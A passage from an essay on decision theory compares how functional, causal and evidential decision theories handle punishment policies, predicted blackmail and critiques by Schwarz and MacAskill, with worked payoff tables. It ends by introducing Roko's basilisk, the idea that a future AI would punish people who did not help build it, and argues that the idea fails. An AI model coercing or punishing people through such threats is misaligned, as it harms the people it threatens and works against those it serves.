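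Paying the driver is equivalent to leaving $1,000 behind in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent, full boxes. In both cases, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this difference comes from how the two stories are told. Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money left in the box, while the hitchhiker's story draws attention to death in the desert, and cheating a rescuer also seems immoral. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. This is a fair reason to discount the feeling that one-boxing is absurd when the boxes are transparent, and equally the feeling that the hitchhiker should pay.

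### When a policy of punishing pays

None of the nine dilemmas in the FDT paper requires the agent to decide whether to punish someone. The condition below comes from applying FDT's rule to the earlier example, in which an agent wants a person to comply. The probabilities are invented for illustration. Her compliance is worth 1,000 to the agent, and the agent would lose 100 by punishing her for refusing. She predicts what the agent would do if she refused, then decides whether to comply. A CDT agent would not punish her once she had refused.

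Call the value of compliance G and the cost of punishing c. Let q₁ be the chance that she complies if the agent punishes refusals, and q₀ the chance that she complies if it does not. With a policy of punishing, the agent gains G with probability q₁ and loses c with probability 1 − q₁, so it expects q₁G − (1 − q₁)c. Without the policy it expects q₀G. It therefore adopts the policy when

(q₁ − q₀)G > (1 − q₁)c.

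The left side is the value of the extra compliance the policy produces, and the right side is the expected loss from punishing someone who refuses anyway.

| Chance of compliance with the policy | Chance without it | Cost of punishing | Expected payoff with the policy | Expected payoff without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 100 | 890 | 200 |
| 20% | 20% | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| 90% | 20% | 10,000 | −100 | 200 |
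| 99.95% | 20% | 1,000,000 | 499.50 | 200 |

In the first row, the agent punishes refusals. In the second, it lets them pass, because the policy has no effect on what she does and the agent would bear the cost of punishing for no benefit. When that cost is low, the policy does not need a large effect. At a cost of 100, it is worth adopting if it raises the chance of compliance from 20% to above about 27.3%.

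The third and fourth rows show what happens when the agent loses a lot by punishing. In the third row, a loss of 10,000 makes the policy a bad one, even though it would raise compliance from 20% to 90%. But if the threat almost never fails, as in the fourth row, a timeless agent will adopt the policy even though carrying it out would ruin the agent. Gauthier's 1994 test rules out such threats. Yudkowsky and Soares list his 1994 paper among the forerunners of FDT, but on this point their theory matches his original position. A small error in the estimated chance of compliance can also reverse the result. If the true chance in the fourth row were 99.9% instead of 99.95%, the policy would be worth −1, which is worse than making no threat.

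The condition does not include how much the punishment hurts the target. A selfish agent cares about this harm only because it affects whether the target complies, so it has no reason to do more harm than it needs to. Suppose the target would lose 300 by complying and 1,500 by being punished. If she cares only about her average loss, she will comply as long as she expects the agent to punish more than one refusal in five. The agent could then punish a random quarter of refusals. If 90% of targets still complied, it would expect 897.50, compared with 890 if it punished every refusal.

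If a policy of rewarding compliance with 100 also raises the chance of compliance from 20% to 90%, the same calculation gives the agent an expected 0.9 × 900 = 810. The policy of punishing is worth 80 more because the agent would have to punish only 10% of the time, rather than give a reward 90% of the time. As targets become better at forecasting the agent and more willing to yield, the agent's expected loss from punishing falls towards zero. This is part of why threats appeal to an agent that others can predict, but it applies only if the targets do yield.

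### Whose forecasts depend on the agent?

The agent does not have to send the target a message, because she can predict what it would do if she refused and comply out of fear. This requires her to be able to predict the agent and to be willing to give in. If either condition is missing, q₁ equals q₀ and the agent has no reason to punish her. This is true of a target who has never heard of the agent, and also of one who predicts it perfectly but refuses anyway.

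Suppose that the target complies exactly when she expects punishment, and that her forecast is right with probability a, whatever the agent's policy is. Then q₁ = a and q₀ = 1 − a, and the condition becomes

a > (G + c) / (2G + c).

With G = 1,000 and c = 100, she has to be right more than about 52.4% of the time.

| Accuracy of her forecast | Payoff if the agent punishes | Payoff if it does not |
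|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 500 |
| 60% | 560 | 400 |
| 90% | 890 | 100 |
| 99% | 989 | 10 |

More accurate forecasts help an agent that punishes refusals. They hurt an agent that lets refusals pass, because fewer people then comply out of a mistaken fear of punishment. If punishing costs 10,000, the accuracy needed to make it worthwhile rises to about 91.7%. So punishing someone whose forecasts are only somewhat better than chance might make sense if it costs little, but not if it costs a lot.

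However, a predictor's accuracy alone does not give the agent a reason to punish. Suppose 90% of people in a town retaliate when someone crosses them, and a newcomer assumes that everyone does. She is right 90% of the time, but she would make the same forecast about a resident who never retaliates. Her forecast does not depend on that resident's decision function, so he gains nothing from punishing her unless others hear about it. For the same reason, the agent cannot find q₁ and q₀ just by comparing people who punish with people who do not. As in the smoking lesion problem, the correlation can come from a common cause. If punishers mostly live in strict towns where everyone complies anyway, they will get more compliance, but an agent there that stopped punishing would get just as much.

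Real people fall somewhere in between. A person who has known the agent for years may have a good sense of how he would react, and her forecast would probably have been different if he were more forgiving. A stranger mostly guesses from what people in general do. The agent's decision depends on the difference between q₁ and q₀, but without an agreed way to measure how far a forecast depends on him, this is often the number he is least able to estimate.

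The agent's choice also depends on whether it can tell which of its targets can predict what it will do. Suppose it deals with 1,000 people, of whom 100 can predict whether it punishes refusals. Those 100 comply 90% of the time if it does and 20% if it does not. The other 900 cannot predict this and comply 20% of the time either way.

| Policy | Total expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Punish nobody | 200,000 |
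| Punish anyone who refuses | 197,000 |
| Punish only refusers who could read the agent | 269,000 |

Punishing everyone who refuses is slightly worse for the agent than punishing nobody, because it loses more by punishing the 900 people who could not predict it than it gains by deterring the 100 who could. The agent gains nothing from punishing people who could not predict it, so it exempts them if it can identify them. If it cannot, it punishes all refusals only when more than about 10.4% of the people it deals with can predict it, and it then also punishes people whom the threat could not have influenced. The share of people who can predict the agent therefore matters to the claim that a future AI would punish people who did not help to build it.

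The exemption can't extend to people who tried to predict the agent's behavior and got it wrong. If the agent spared everyone who honestly expected no punishment, anyone with that expectation could refuse safely, and the expectation would turn out to be correct. Exempting people who never had any way to predict the agent's behavior doesn't create this problem, as long as they didn't avoid finding out in order to qualify.

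Timing doesn't matter to a timeless agent the way it does to a CDT agent that can rewrite itself. The program exempted Ada because she relied on its February code. If it had already been a timeless agent in February, it would have punished her as well as Ben. Her copy of that code would compute the same function as the program, so her forecast would depend on what that function returns.

### After deterrence has failed

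In the first row of the table of policies, one target in ten refuses even though the agent's policy is to punish refusal. Over 1,000 such targets, the agent carries out 100 punishments, losing 10,000 in total. It punishes only people the policy failed to deter, and the punishments don't change what they did. This is true of any deterrence policy, because the people it deters do nothing that would trigger the punishment.

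The agent knows all this when it punishes. Unlike a CDT agent, an FDT agent uses the refusal only to identify which output it is choosing, namely what its function returns on the input "she refused". If that output is "punish", a target who forecasts it complies 90% of the time, and the agent expects 890. If it is "let it pass", the agent expects 200. The agent punishes because of this difference, not because it believes that the target will turn out to have complied or that a signal travels back to when she decided. Punishing still leaves it 100 worse off in the case it is actually in.

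Yudkowsky and Soares defend the same behaviour in an agent being blackmailed. Their agent sticks to its policy even when it knows the blackmailer has mispredicted it, because such agents do better on average. They do not discuss a punisher whose target has mispredicted it, but under their rule the punisher would also stick to its policy.

An agent that updates on the refusal never punishes. Targets who can predict this comply only 20% of the time, so the agent gets 200,000 from 1,000 targets. The timeless agent gets 890,000 after subtracting the cost of its 100 futile punishments.

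An agent that punishes refusals can undo its own policy if it treats each refusal as evidence about whether that person can read it. Suppose 40% of the people it meets can read it, with the same chances of compliance as before, and it cannot tell who they are. Punishing all refusals is then worth 428 per person, against 200 for punishing none. Only 10% of the people who can read the agent would refuse, compared with 80% of the others, so when somebody refuses, the chance that she can read it falls from 40% to about 7.7%. That is below the 10.4% needed to make punishing worthwhile, so an agent that reapplied the condition with the new figure would not punish her or anyone else who refused. People who can read the agent would foresee this, and its payoff would fall back to 200. A timeless agent avoids the problem by using the original 40% throughout. It can still respond to independent evidence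 that a particular person could not read it, because a policy can specify different acts for different observations.

Suppose the target has already chosen, and an EDT agent must decide whether to set a machine to punish a refusal before it finds out what she did. It sets the machine to punish, because doing so would be evidence that she foresaw this and complied. If it finds out first that she refused, it does not punish. It would therefore pay up to 690, the difference between 890 and 200, to avoid finding out. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, and they count it against EDT that information can have negative value for the agent. Whether or not it found out first, a CDT agent would leave the machine off and a timeless agent would punish a refusal, so neither would pay to stay ignorant.

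In the MIRI exchange, Soares explains in another way why an agent should not update. An accurate predictor has to imagine the agent in situations that may never happen, and what the agent would do in them determines how the predictor treats it. Soares is discussing a blackmail letter, but the reasoning also applies to a target deciding whether to refuse. She imagines refusing and predicts what the agent would do next. If she forecasts perfectly, foresees punishment and yields, the refusal happens only in her imagination, so a perfectly predictable agent loses nothing by being ready to punish. This reasoning helps less when forecasts are imperfect, because some refusals are then real and the agent has to rely on the argument from averages.

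Topper (2020) gives a related argument in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*. A deterministic decision function f always returns the same output for the same input x. So whether we ask "what will happen if I choose c?" before a decision or "what would have happened if I had chosen c?" afterwards, we are asking what would be true if f(x) were c. This shows that an agent should not evaluate the same decision differently once it has made it. But a refusal is new information and changes x, so someone who thinks the agent should update on the refusal can accept Topper's whole argument.

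Soares's anonymous correspondent objects that FDT may be best in advance, but an agent that cares about its own life from now on should do whatever is best given what it now knows. Soares replies that anyone able to make commitments should commit now to acting as FDT recommends in all problems that begin in the future, and that a CDT agent should agree. He has also made stronger commitments covering problems that began in his past, but he concedes that no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to do the same, because CDT is internally consistent. He addresses his case to people who have not yet settled on a theory.

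For those people, Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the fact that FDT agents get more of what they want. They point out that supporters of every theory would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good. Parfit's reply to Gauthier applies here too. He could agree that the daughter is lucky to have the disposition and still hold that she acts irrationally whenever it makes her give something up to carry out a useless punishment. The figures of 890 and 200 show which disposition is more profitable, and both sides accept them.

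The 2010 version of TDT probably treats rewards and punishments differently, because it seems to update on what the agent has seen. A hitchhiker who has reached the city has seen nothing to suggest that the driver misread it, so it can still think "if I were not going to pay, she would have left me behind". An agent whose target has refused to give in to a threat has just seen evidence that the target's choice did not depend on the agent's policy in the way it had hoped, so it may no longer see a reason to punish. Gauthier's 1994 test separates the two cases in a similar way. UDT and FDT agents carry out the policy in both cases if it was worth adopting.

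Whether following through on a threat is permissible is a separate question. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein 1999) describes practices in which a wrongful act justifies threatening a harm that would not itself be justified as a way to prevent the act. Finkelstein argues that in some of these cases, inflicting the harm may become permissible once the threat has failed. The threat's failure can therefore change the moral status of the harm, though it doesn't change a timeless agent's calculation. An agent that cares about its target can count the target's suffering as part of its own loss from punishing, but it may still punish. If it gives the target's loss of 1,500 half the weight of its own losses, its loss from punishing rises from 100 to 850. With compliance at 90% under the policy and 20% without it, the agent expects 815 from punishing refusals and 200 from letting them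 pass, so it still punishes.

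## Should an agent pay a blackmailer who predicted its answer?

The target of a threat also has a policy, and a blackmailer who can predict it will use that prediction to choose her victims. CDT and EDT agents pay such a blackmailer. An FDT agent refuses, as long as the blackmailer's predictions are rarely wrong.

### Mechanical blackmail

The standard case comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who adapted it from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and publishes the information unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She wants the money but fears the exposure, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the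 letter. In the first version of the case, her predictions are perfect.

A CDT agent that receives the letter loses $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, so it pays. An EDT agent also pays, because refusing would be evidence that it will lose the larger amount. The blackmailer can foresee that both agents will pay, so she can safely blackmail either one. Before she made her prediction, a binding commitment to refuse would have been worth up to $1,000 to either agent.

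The FDT agent considers what would happen if its decision function returned "refuse" on the input "letter". The blackmailer would have predicted the refusal and not started the program, so the agent would lose nothing. If the function returned "pay", she would have started the program and the agent would lose $1,000. The agent therefore refuses to pay, and so never receives the letter.

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an FDT agent never receives a letter, so its policy of refusing loses it nothing. Suppose instead that the blackmailer always recognises someone who would pay, but wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability e. A refuser then loses e × $1,000,000 on average, and a payer always loses $1,000.

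| Chance e of misjudging a refuser | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Either |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent refuses at an error rate of 0.09% and pays at "0.011%". By their own arithmetic, the second figure should be 0.11%, because refusing is much cheaper than paying at an error rate of 0.011%.

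So an agent following FDT sometimes pays. If the blackmailer demands d and threatens harm H, the agent refuses when e, the chance that she misjudges a refuser, is below d/H. For a demand of $500,000 with the same threat, it would refuse even if she misjudged almost half of all refusers. For a demand of $1, it would refuse only if she misjudged fewer than one in a million. If she also overlooks some payers, and a payer gets the letter only with probability s, the agent refuses when e × H is less than s × d. With s at 90%, the agent breaks even at the error rate of 0.09%. If a blackmailer threatens everyone whatever she predicts, e and s both equal 1, and the agent pays her. This gives blackmailers a reason to stop predicting.

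The blackmailer also loses $1,000,000 whenever she picks a refuser by mistake. This should make her careful, but not necessarily careful enough to bring e below 0.1%. If 90% of people would pay and 10% would refuse, she collects $900 and loses e × $100,000 on average per person she considers, so she profits at any error rate under 0.9%. At 0.5%, she would still profit, and an FDT agent would pay her. If half of all people refused, she would profit only at error rates under 0.1%. Her fear of exposure therefore protects a refuser less when few other people refuse.

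### The termite letter

The XOR blackmail gets its name from the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". A rumour has reached the agent that its house has termites, which would mean $1,000,000 in damage. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how the agent would respond to a letter from her. In the letter, she tells the agent that she knows whether it has termites, and that she has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

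(i) The rumour is false, and the agent will pay her $1,000 on receiving the letter.

(ii) The rumour is true, and the agent will not pay her on receiving the letter.

The blackmailer is never wrong, and she sends the letter only when its contents are true. Strictly speaking, she does not threaten anyone, since she did not bring the termites and cannot remove them.

An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. It reasons that if it pays, statement (i) must be the true one and the house is sound, so it loses only $1,000. If it refuses, statement (ii) must be true and it loses $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because it reasons that its act cannot affect whether the house already has termites, so paying would only cost it $1,000.

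The FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. The output of its function affects in which cases the letter comes, but not whether there are termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The letter comes, and the agent loses $1,000 | No letter, and the agent loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
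| Refuse | No letter, and the agent loses nothing | The letter comes, and the agent loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent thinks it would still have received the letter, would still have termites, and would be $1,000 poorer, which implies that a predictor who never errs made an error. The FDT agent thinks the predictor would have foreseen the payment and, given the termites, would have sent no letter. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the CDT agent's answer as a symptom of reasoning that fails it in other problems. The CDT agent holds the prediction fixed, which does no harm here but leads it to pay in mechanical blackmail.

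The termite letter is a stronger objection to EDT than the smoking lesion. In the smoking case, defenders of EDT can say that a smoker who notices her own craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence. This reply, called the tickle defence, does not help with the termite letter, because an EDT agent pays even if it knows itself perfectly and knows that it will pay. It would refuse if it could settle its policy before any letter came, since at that stage its policy is no evidence about termites.

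Much of the dispute over blackmail is also about which people to compare. Among those who receive the letter, people who pay never have termites and people who refuse always do. Comparing only these people suggests that paying saves $999,000. Across everyone the predictor considered, however, those who would refuse are $990 better off on average than those who would pay.

### Schwarz's dollar

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a woman who will be ruined if an indiscretion becomes public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay and calls the advice to refuse insane. An FDT agent refuses because someone who refuses would probably never have received the demand. Schwarz replies that she *has* received it: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In his example, the blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable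 but not infallible, so an FDT agent could end up in this position. The victim is also certain that nothing similar will happen to her again, so refusing cannot deter future blackmailers.

The case is less general than it looks because the demand is so small. If ruin would cost the agent $1,000,000, an FDT agent pays the $1 unless the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million, and few real blackmailers are that good. When a reader raised this point, Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying a blackmailer who is fallible enough, but he held, correctly, that some possible blackmailer is reliable enough for an FDT agent to refuse. If a blackmailer misjudges one refuser in ten million, ten million payers lose $10 million in total, while ten million refusers lose $1 million, all of it from one person. Schwarz asks what that one person should do, and that person gains nothing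 from the money the others saved.

Yudkowsky and Soares have two main replies. The first is that a CDT agent would bind itself to refuse if it had the chance in time, and if binding oneself is rational, so is predictably acting as though one were bound. Lewis and Parfit reject that inference in the dispute over deterrence, and Schwarz can reject it here. The second is that an FDT agent holding the letter would not want to switch to CDT even for an hour, because it thinks an agent that made such switches would attract more blackmail. This shows that FDT agents do not come to regret their theory, which CDT agents sometimes do, but it doesn't show that an agent who refuses and is ruined benefits from refusing.

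*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to soften the disagreement by treating the pull towards refusing as a consideration from outside decision theory, similar to cooperating with one's past self. It claims that this leads to the same recommendations in practice. A person who resolved years ago never to pay a blackmailer might well feel that she owes something to that resolution. Under FDT, someone who had never thought about blackmail before the letter came should also refuse, but it is less clear what she owes to her past self.

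The other reply is that refusers do better on average. Schwarz objects that this depends on how one measures success. With the mechanical blackmailer's stakes and an error rate of 0.05%, the two obvious measures give opposite results.

| Whom the comparison covers | Average loss of those who pay | Average loss of those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone the blackmailer considers | $1,000 | $500 |
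| Only those who receive the letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Schwarz grants that it makes sense to consider how an agent's dispositions affect the choices it will face, as an engineer would if she wanted to build an agent that does well over its whole life. But the best design depends on the agent's environment. If someone hunted down FDT agents and offered them only bad options, the engineer would be wise not to build one. Schwarz thinks that in a world like ours, she could also build an agent that refuses blackmail by giving a CDT agent some pride.

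In the discussion below his post, Schwarz proposes judging the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. He thinks this test is somewhat more adequate than average success and expects selfish CDT agents to do better on it than selfish FDT agents, but he admits that he cannot prove it is the right test. Judging by the termite letter, it is not neutral either. If we compare everyone who has received the letter, the EDT agents who pay do best by far. CDT agents come out ahead only if we compare people whose houses are in the same condition, and CDT itself recommends holding that condition fixed while the act varies.

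### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win in every environment. FDT agents would do badly against a demon like the one in Newcomb's Revenge, or a mind reader who paid only followers of EDT. They limit their claim to "fair problems", in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that dilemma. They have not managed to construct an intuitively fair dilemma in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

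They also admit that they cannot define fairness exactly, and in a footnote they describe a game that shows why. Someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win. The punishment depends only on what the player does, so the game seems to meet their definition of fairness. They reply that the game is unfair to the FDT agent, and that the right comparison is with a CDT agent playing against a copy of a CDT agent. But they have no general method for turning a problem unfair to one theory into a matching problem unfair to another.

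Schwarz asks what it means for the outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If evidential dependence is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, since what the agent gets depends partly on the contents of a box, which it can't control. Schwarz thinks there may be a reading on which FDT agents do get more in many fair problems, but that reading is tailored to FDT. On the evidence so far he is right, so FDT's record in fair problems carries little weight as an independent argument for the theory.

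The definition of a fair problem also excludes much ordinary blackmail. The mechanical blackmailer's case is fair because her choice depends only on how the agent would respond to her letter. A human blackmailer may instead judge her victim by how he behaved in an earlier quarrel or whether he tips generously. Because she is responding to his conduct in other situations, a theory that does well in fair problems might do badly against her.

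Schwarz uses his Procreation case to argue that FDT agents can do worse even when nobody has set out to punish them. A man is wondering whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he would much rather exist in misery than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, there is a significant chance that he would never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent in his place treats his own birth as settled, has no children and lives happily.

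Suppose a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 90 and never existing 0. The man then has children if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that his father's choice depended on the same output as his own.

Readers of Schwarz's post made two objections. One is that the two men face different problems, because the FDT agent chooses between misery and never having existed, while the CDT agent chooses between misery and happiness. The other is that the story is impossible. The father would have had children only if his own birth had depended in the same way on the grandfather's choice, and so on back through the generations, until some ancestor had no such reason to have children and so had none. Schwarz answers that the man only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can both handle such a belief without paradox.

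The second objection also fails for another reason. The family needs only one ancestor who wrongly believed that his father had faced this choice, and every later son who believed it would be right. The descendants would all be miserable but, by their own values, better off than if the line had ended. The CDT agent's line ends with one happy man. Whether FDT does worse in Procreation therefore depends on whether people who are never born count as having lost something. The case is still uncomfortable for FDT, because each of these men gives up his happiness to secure a birth that has already happened.

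### The bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill criticizes the same feature of the theory. Under a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he describes a case in which FDT violates it.

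An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and an agent who takes that box will set off the bomb and burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box it would choose. She would put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and would otherwise keep the left box empty. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. She wrote in a note that she predicted "right" and so put the bomb in the left box. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another agent or face another prediction.

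CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns. It reasons that if its function returned "left", the simulation would have done the same, the predictor would not have put a bomb in the box, and the agent would have saved $100. MacAskill finds this recommendation much less plausible than the worst advice that EDT or CDT gives.

The FDT agent takes the left box because that policy has a much lower expected cost. An agent with this policy finds a bomb there only if the predictor fails, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Even if the agent valued its life at a trillion dollars, the risk would cost it a trillionth of a dollar on average, while the other policy costs a certain $100. Schwarz's case has the same structure, with hush money in place of the $100. But MacAskill's case removes the usual reasons for refusing to pay, because nobody profits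 from the $100 and nobody else is left in the universe who could be encouraged to make threats.

MacAskill's case doesn't specify whether the simulated agent read the same note as the real one. If it did, the predictor forecast what the agent does on reading the note, and the FDT agent takes the left box. If the simulated agent saw no note, the real agent has a different input and could follow the policy "take the left box unless a note reports a bomb there". The predictor would then forecast "left" and almost always leave the box empty, and in the rare case of an error the agent would pay $100 and live. MacAskill must mean the first version, since FDT and CDT agents both survive in the second.

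Two posts, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, defend FDT in the bomb case. The second argues from subjunctive dependence that if the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can accept this dependence but deny that it matters to someone who can see the bomb.

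Some defenders compare the burning agent to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and then complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike a gambler who already knows the result, this agent can still pay $100 to avoid burning. The comparison assumes that the agent's only real choice was its policy, which MacAskill disputes.

Defenders have a better answer to Guaranteed Payoffs itself. Once the hitchhiker has reached the city, he also knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring. He can keep $1,000 or give it away. If he cares only about money, then under the principle he should keep it, and drivers who can read him will leave him in the desert. So anyone who accepts the principle and still thinks he should pay has to say that he cares about something else, such as honesty or gratitude. That is reasonable for human beings, but then his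 payment no longer supports FDT or counts against CDT.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, describes a case with the same form as the hitchhiker's, except that there is no rescuer to thank and nobody receives anything. A predictor has put everyone in the world into a deep sleep. He wakes the agent only if he predicts that, thirty years after waking, it will painfully cut off its own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and being awake is very good for the agent. Under FDT, the agent should cut off its leg. Bentham's Bulldog objects that by then the chance that the agent is awake is already 100%. Most people who would gladly pay the driver will not want to cut off the leg, which suggests that their willingness to pay depends a good deal on feeling that they owe the driver.

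### Could the letter be part of a simulation?

Some defenders doubt that the victim knows as much as these objections assume. One reader, whom another reader quoted to Schwarz, suggests that the person holding the letter could be either the real victim or the hypothetical one whose answer the blackmailer is working out. If she is the hypothetical one, her refusal stops the blackmailer from writing to the real victim. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

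The idea is more plausible if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation that has experiences, since the agent might then be unable to tell whether it is the real person or the simulation. That uncertainty would also give a CDT agent a reason to refuse, because a decision inside the simulation causes the prediction. But this reason is weaker than it seems. Suppose the blackmailer runs one perfect simulation, and the agent cares only about the real person's money, whether the agent is real or simulated.

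If the agent expects to pay, the letter appears both in the simulation and in reality, so the agent might give each a probability of 50%. Refusing then carries a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000, while paying costs $1,000. The CDT agent therefore pays, unless it is more than 99.9% sure that it is the simulation. If it expects to refuse, only the simulation receives a letter, so an agent that sees one can be sure that it is the simulation, and it refuses. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so a CDT agent that expects to pay will keep paying even if it considers that it may be simulated.

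Bentham's Bulldog has two further objections. First, if we stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, a conscious agent knows it isn't the simulation. Second, a self-interested agent inside a simulation would care about itself, not about what happens to the real person. Defenders can reply to the first that if the agent acts on a difference between itself and its simulation, the simulation may no longer predict it well. The second seems right for purely selfish agents, but it doesn't apply to an agent that wants the real person to do well whichever of the two it is.

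An FDT agent refuses even if it is certain it is real and the blackmailer made her forecast with pencil and paper, as long as that forecast depends on the agent's decision function.

### Impossible suppositions

The FDT calculations above all suppose that the agent's function returns an output that may be logically impossible. FDT has no account of such suppositions, and its critics consider this a serious flaw in the theory rather than a gap to fill later.

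Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime number, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there is none. In such a proof, anything that follows logically from the supposition would be true if the supposition were true. But everything follows logically from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT returned an output that it does not return, the second box in Newcomb's problem would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent reasoning this way could draw any conclusion about the blackmailer.

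Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would be incoherent, meaning that they would break the rules of probability. If the agent supposes the false output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, it is certain of facts that together rule out what it supposes. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference and belief, also applies to FDT. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

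He also asks what else should change when an agent supposes a different output. An agent's function might refuse both this $1,000 demand and a $2,000 demand from someone else. When the agent supposes that it pays the first, should it suppose that it pays the second too? If so, it may refuse the first demand because of the money it would pay on other demands. If not, it needs a rule for treating the two demands separately, and FDT does not include one.

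MacAskill worries in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 would have radically different laws of nature. It might have no atoms, and it would have no blackmailers. He also doubts that most predictors run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT treats that as a mere correlation, so its followers take both boxes. By the same reasoning, an English FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who chose to write to the English simply because most of them pay. FDT therefore protects an agent only from blackmailers whose forecasts depend on how that agent decides, and they may be a minority.

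He also finds it implausible that a tiny change in how the predictor works could turn a mere correlation into a prediction and so reverse what the agent ought to do. This complaint seems weaker, because Yudkowsky and Soares allow dependence to come in degrees, and any theory that compares expected losses will switch its advice at some point. If the mechanical blackmailer's error rate rises from 0.099% to 0.101%, the advice changes from refusing to paying, but the two policies' expected losses are almost equal there. FDT still lacks a way to measure the degree of dependence.

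It would at least need to settle when two things are running the same algorithm, and MacAskill argues that there is no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omits it wherever the ordinary one shows it. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function in different notation if its meaning is reversed on the foreign one. A defender can answer that notation does not matter as long as someone can work out one display from the other. But with enough freedom in translation, a great many physical processes match a great many algorithms. In MacAskill's example, part of the US economy happens to match the agent's decision procedure, so the agent would have to suppose that the economy changes along with its answer.

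Bentham's Bulldog argues that without a solution to these problems FDT never gives any advice, because a predictor's model is never an exact copy of the agent. The obvious repair is for the agent to drop the impossible supposition and instead ask what it would expect to find if it learned that its algorithm returned "refuse". He objects that this turns FDT into a form of EDT. Suppose that a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and that the predictor tests only for the gene. Learning that one's algorithm takes one box would be evidence that one lacks the gene, so the repaired theory would recommend taking one box, even though the choice doesn't affect the gene or the test. The repair would also bring back the advice not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

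Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent also imagines something impossible, because it pictures its act changing while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies that causal theorists do this. When they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine that its decision function returns "one box" and that the contents of the boxes are unchanged, which is possible if the predictor is fallible.

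The objection is serious for FDT as a procedure that an agent could follow, especially against human blackmailers, whose forecasts only loosely resemble the agent's reasoning. It is a much weaker objection to being someone who refuses. Schwarz himself asks why the agent should not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who refuses in this situation, a supposition that could be true. To avoid the trouble with genes, one can ask what the blackmailer would have done if somebody had changed the agent's disposition before she studied it. In principle, an experiment could answer this causal question. Experimenters could choose 10,000 agents at random, give them a policy of refusing, let the blackmailer study them, and count the letters she sends. If she sent five, the error rate would be about 0.05%, and a CDT agent that could still choose its disposition would choose to refuse, for the same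 reason as an FDT agent and without having to suppose impossible arithmetic. The experiment would not settle whether the five agents who received letters should pay.

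## Would a future AI punish people who did not help to build it?

In an acausal threat, the threatener sends no message and has no other causal contact with the target, so the threat works only because the target predicts what the threatener will do. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, the idea that a powerful future AI would punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. The argument for this idea fails because people today cannot tell what such an AI would do, and hardly anyone gives in to the threat.

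### What Roko and Yudkowsky wrote

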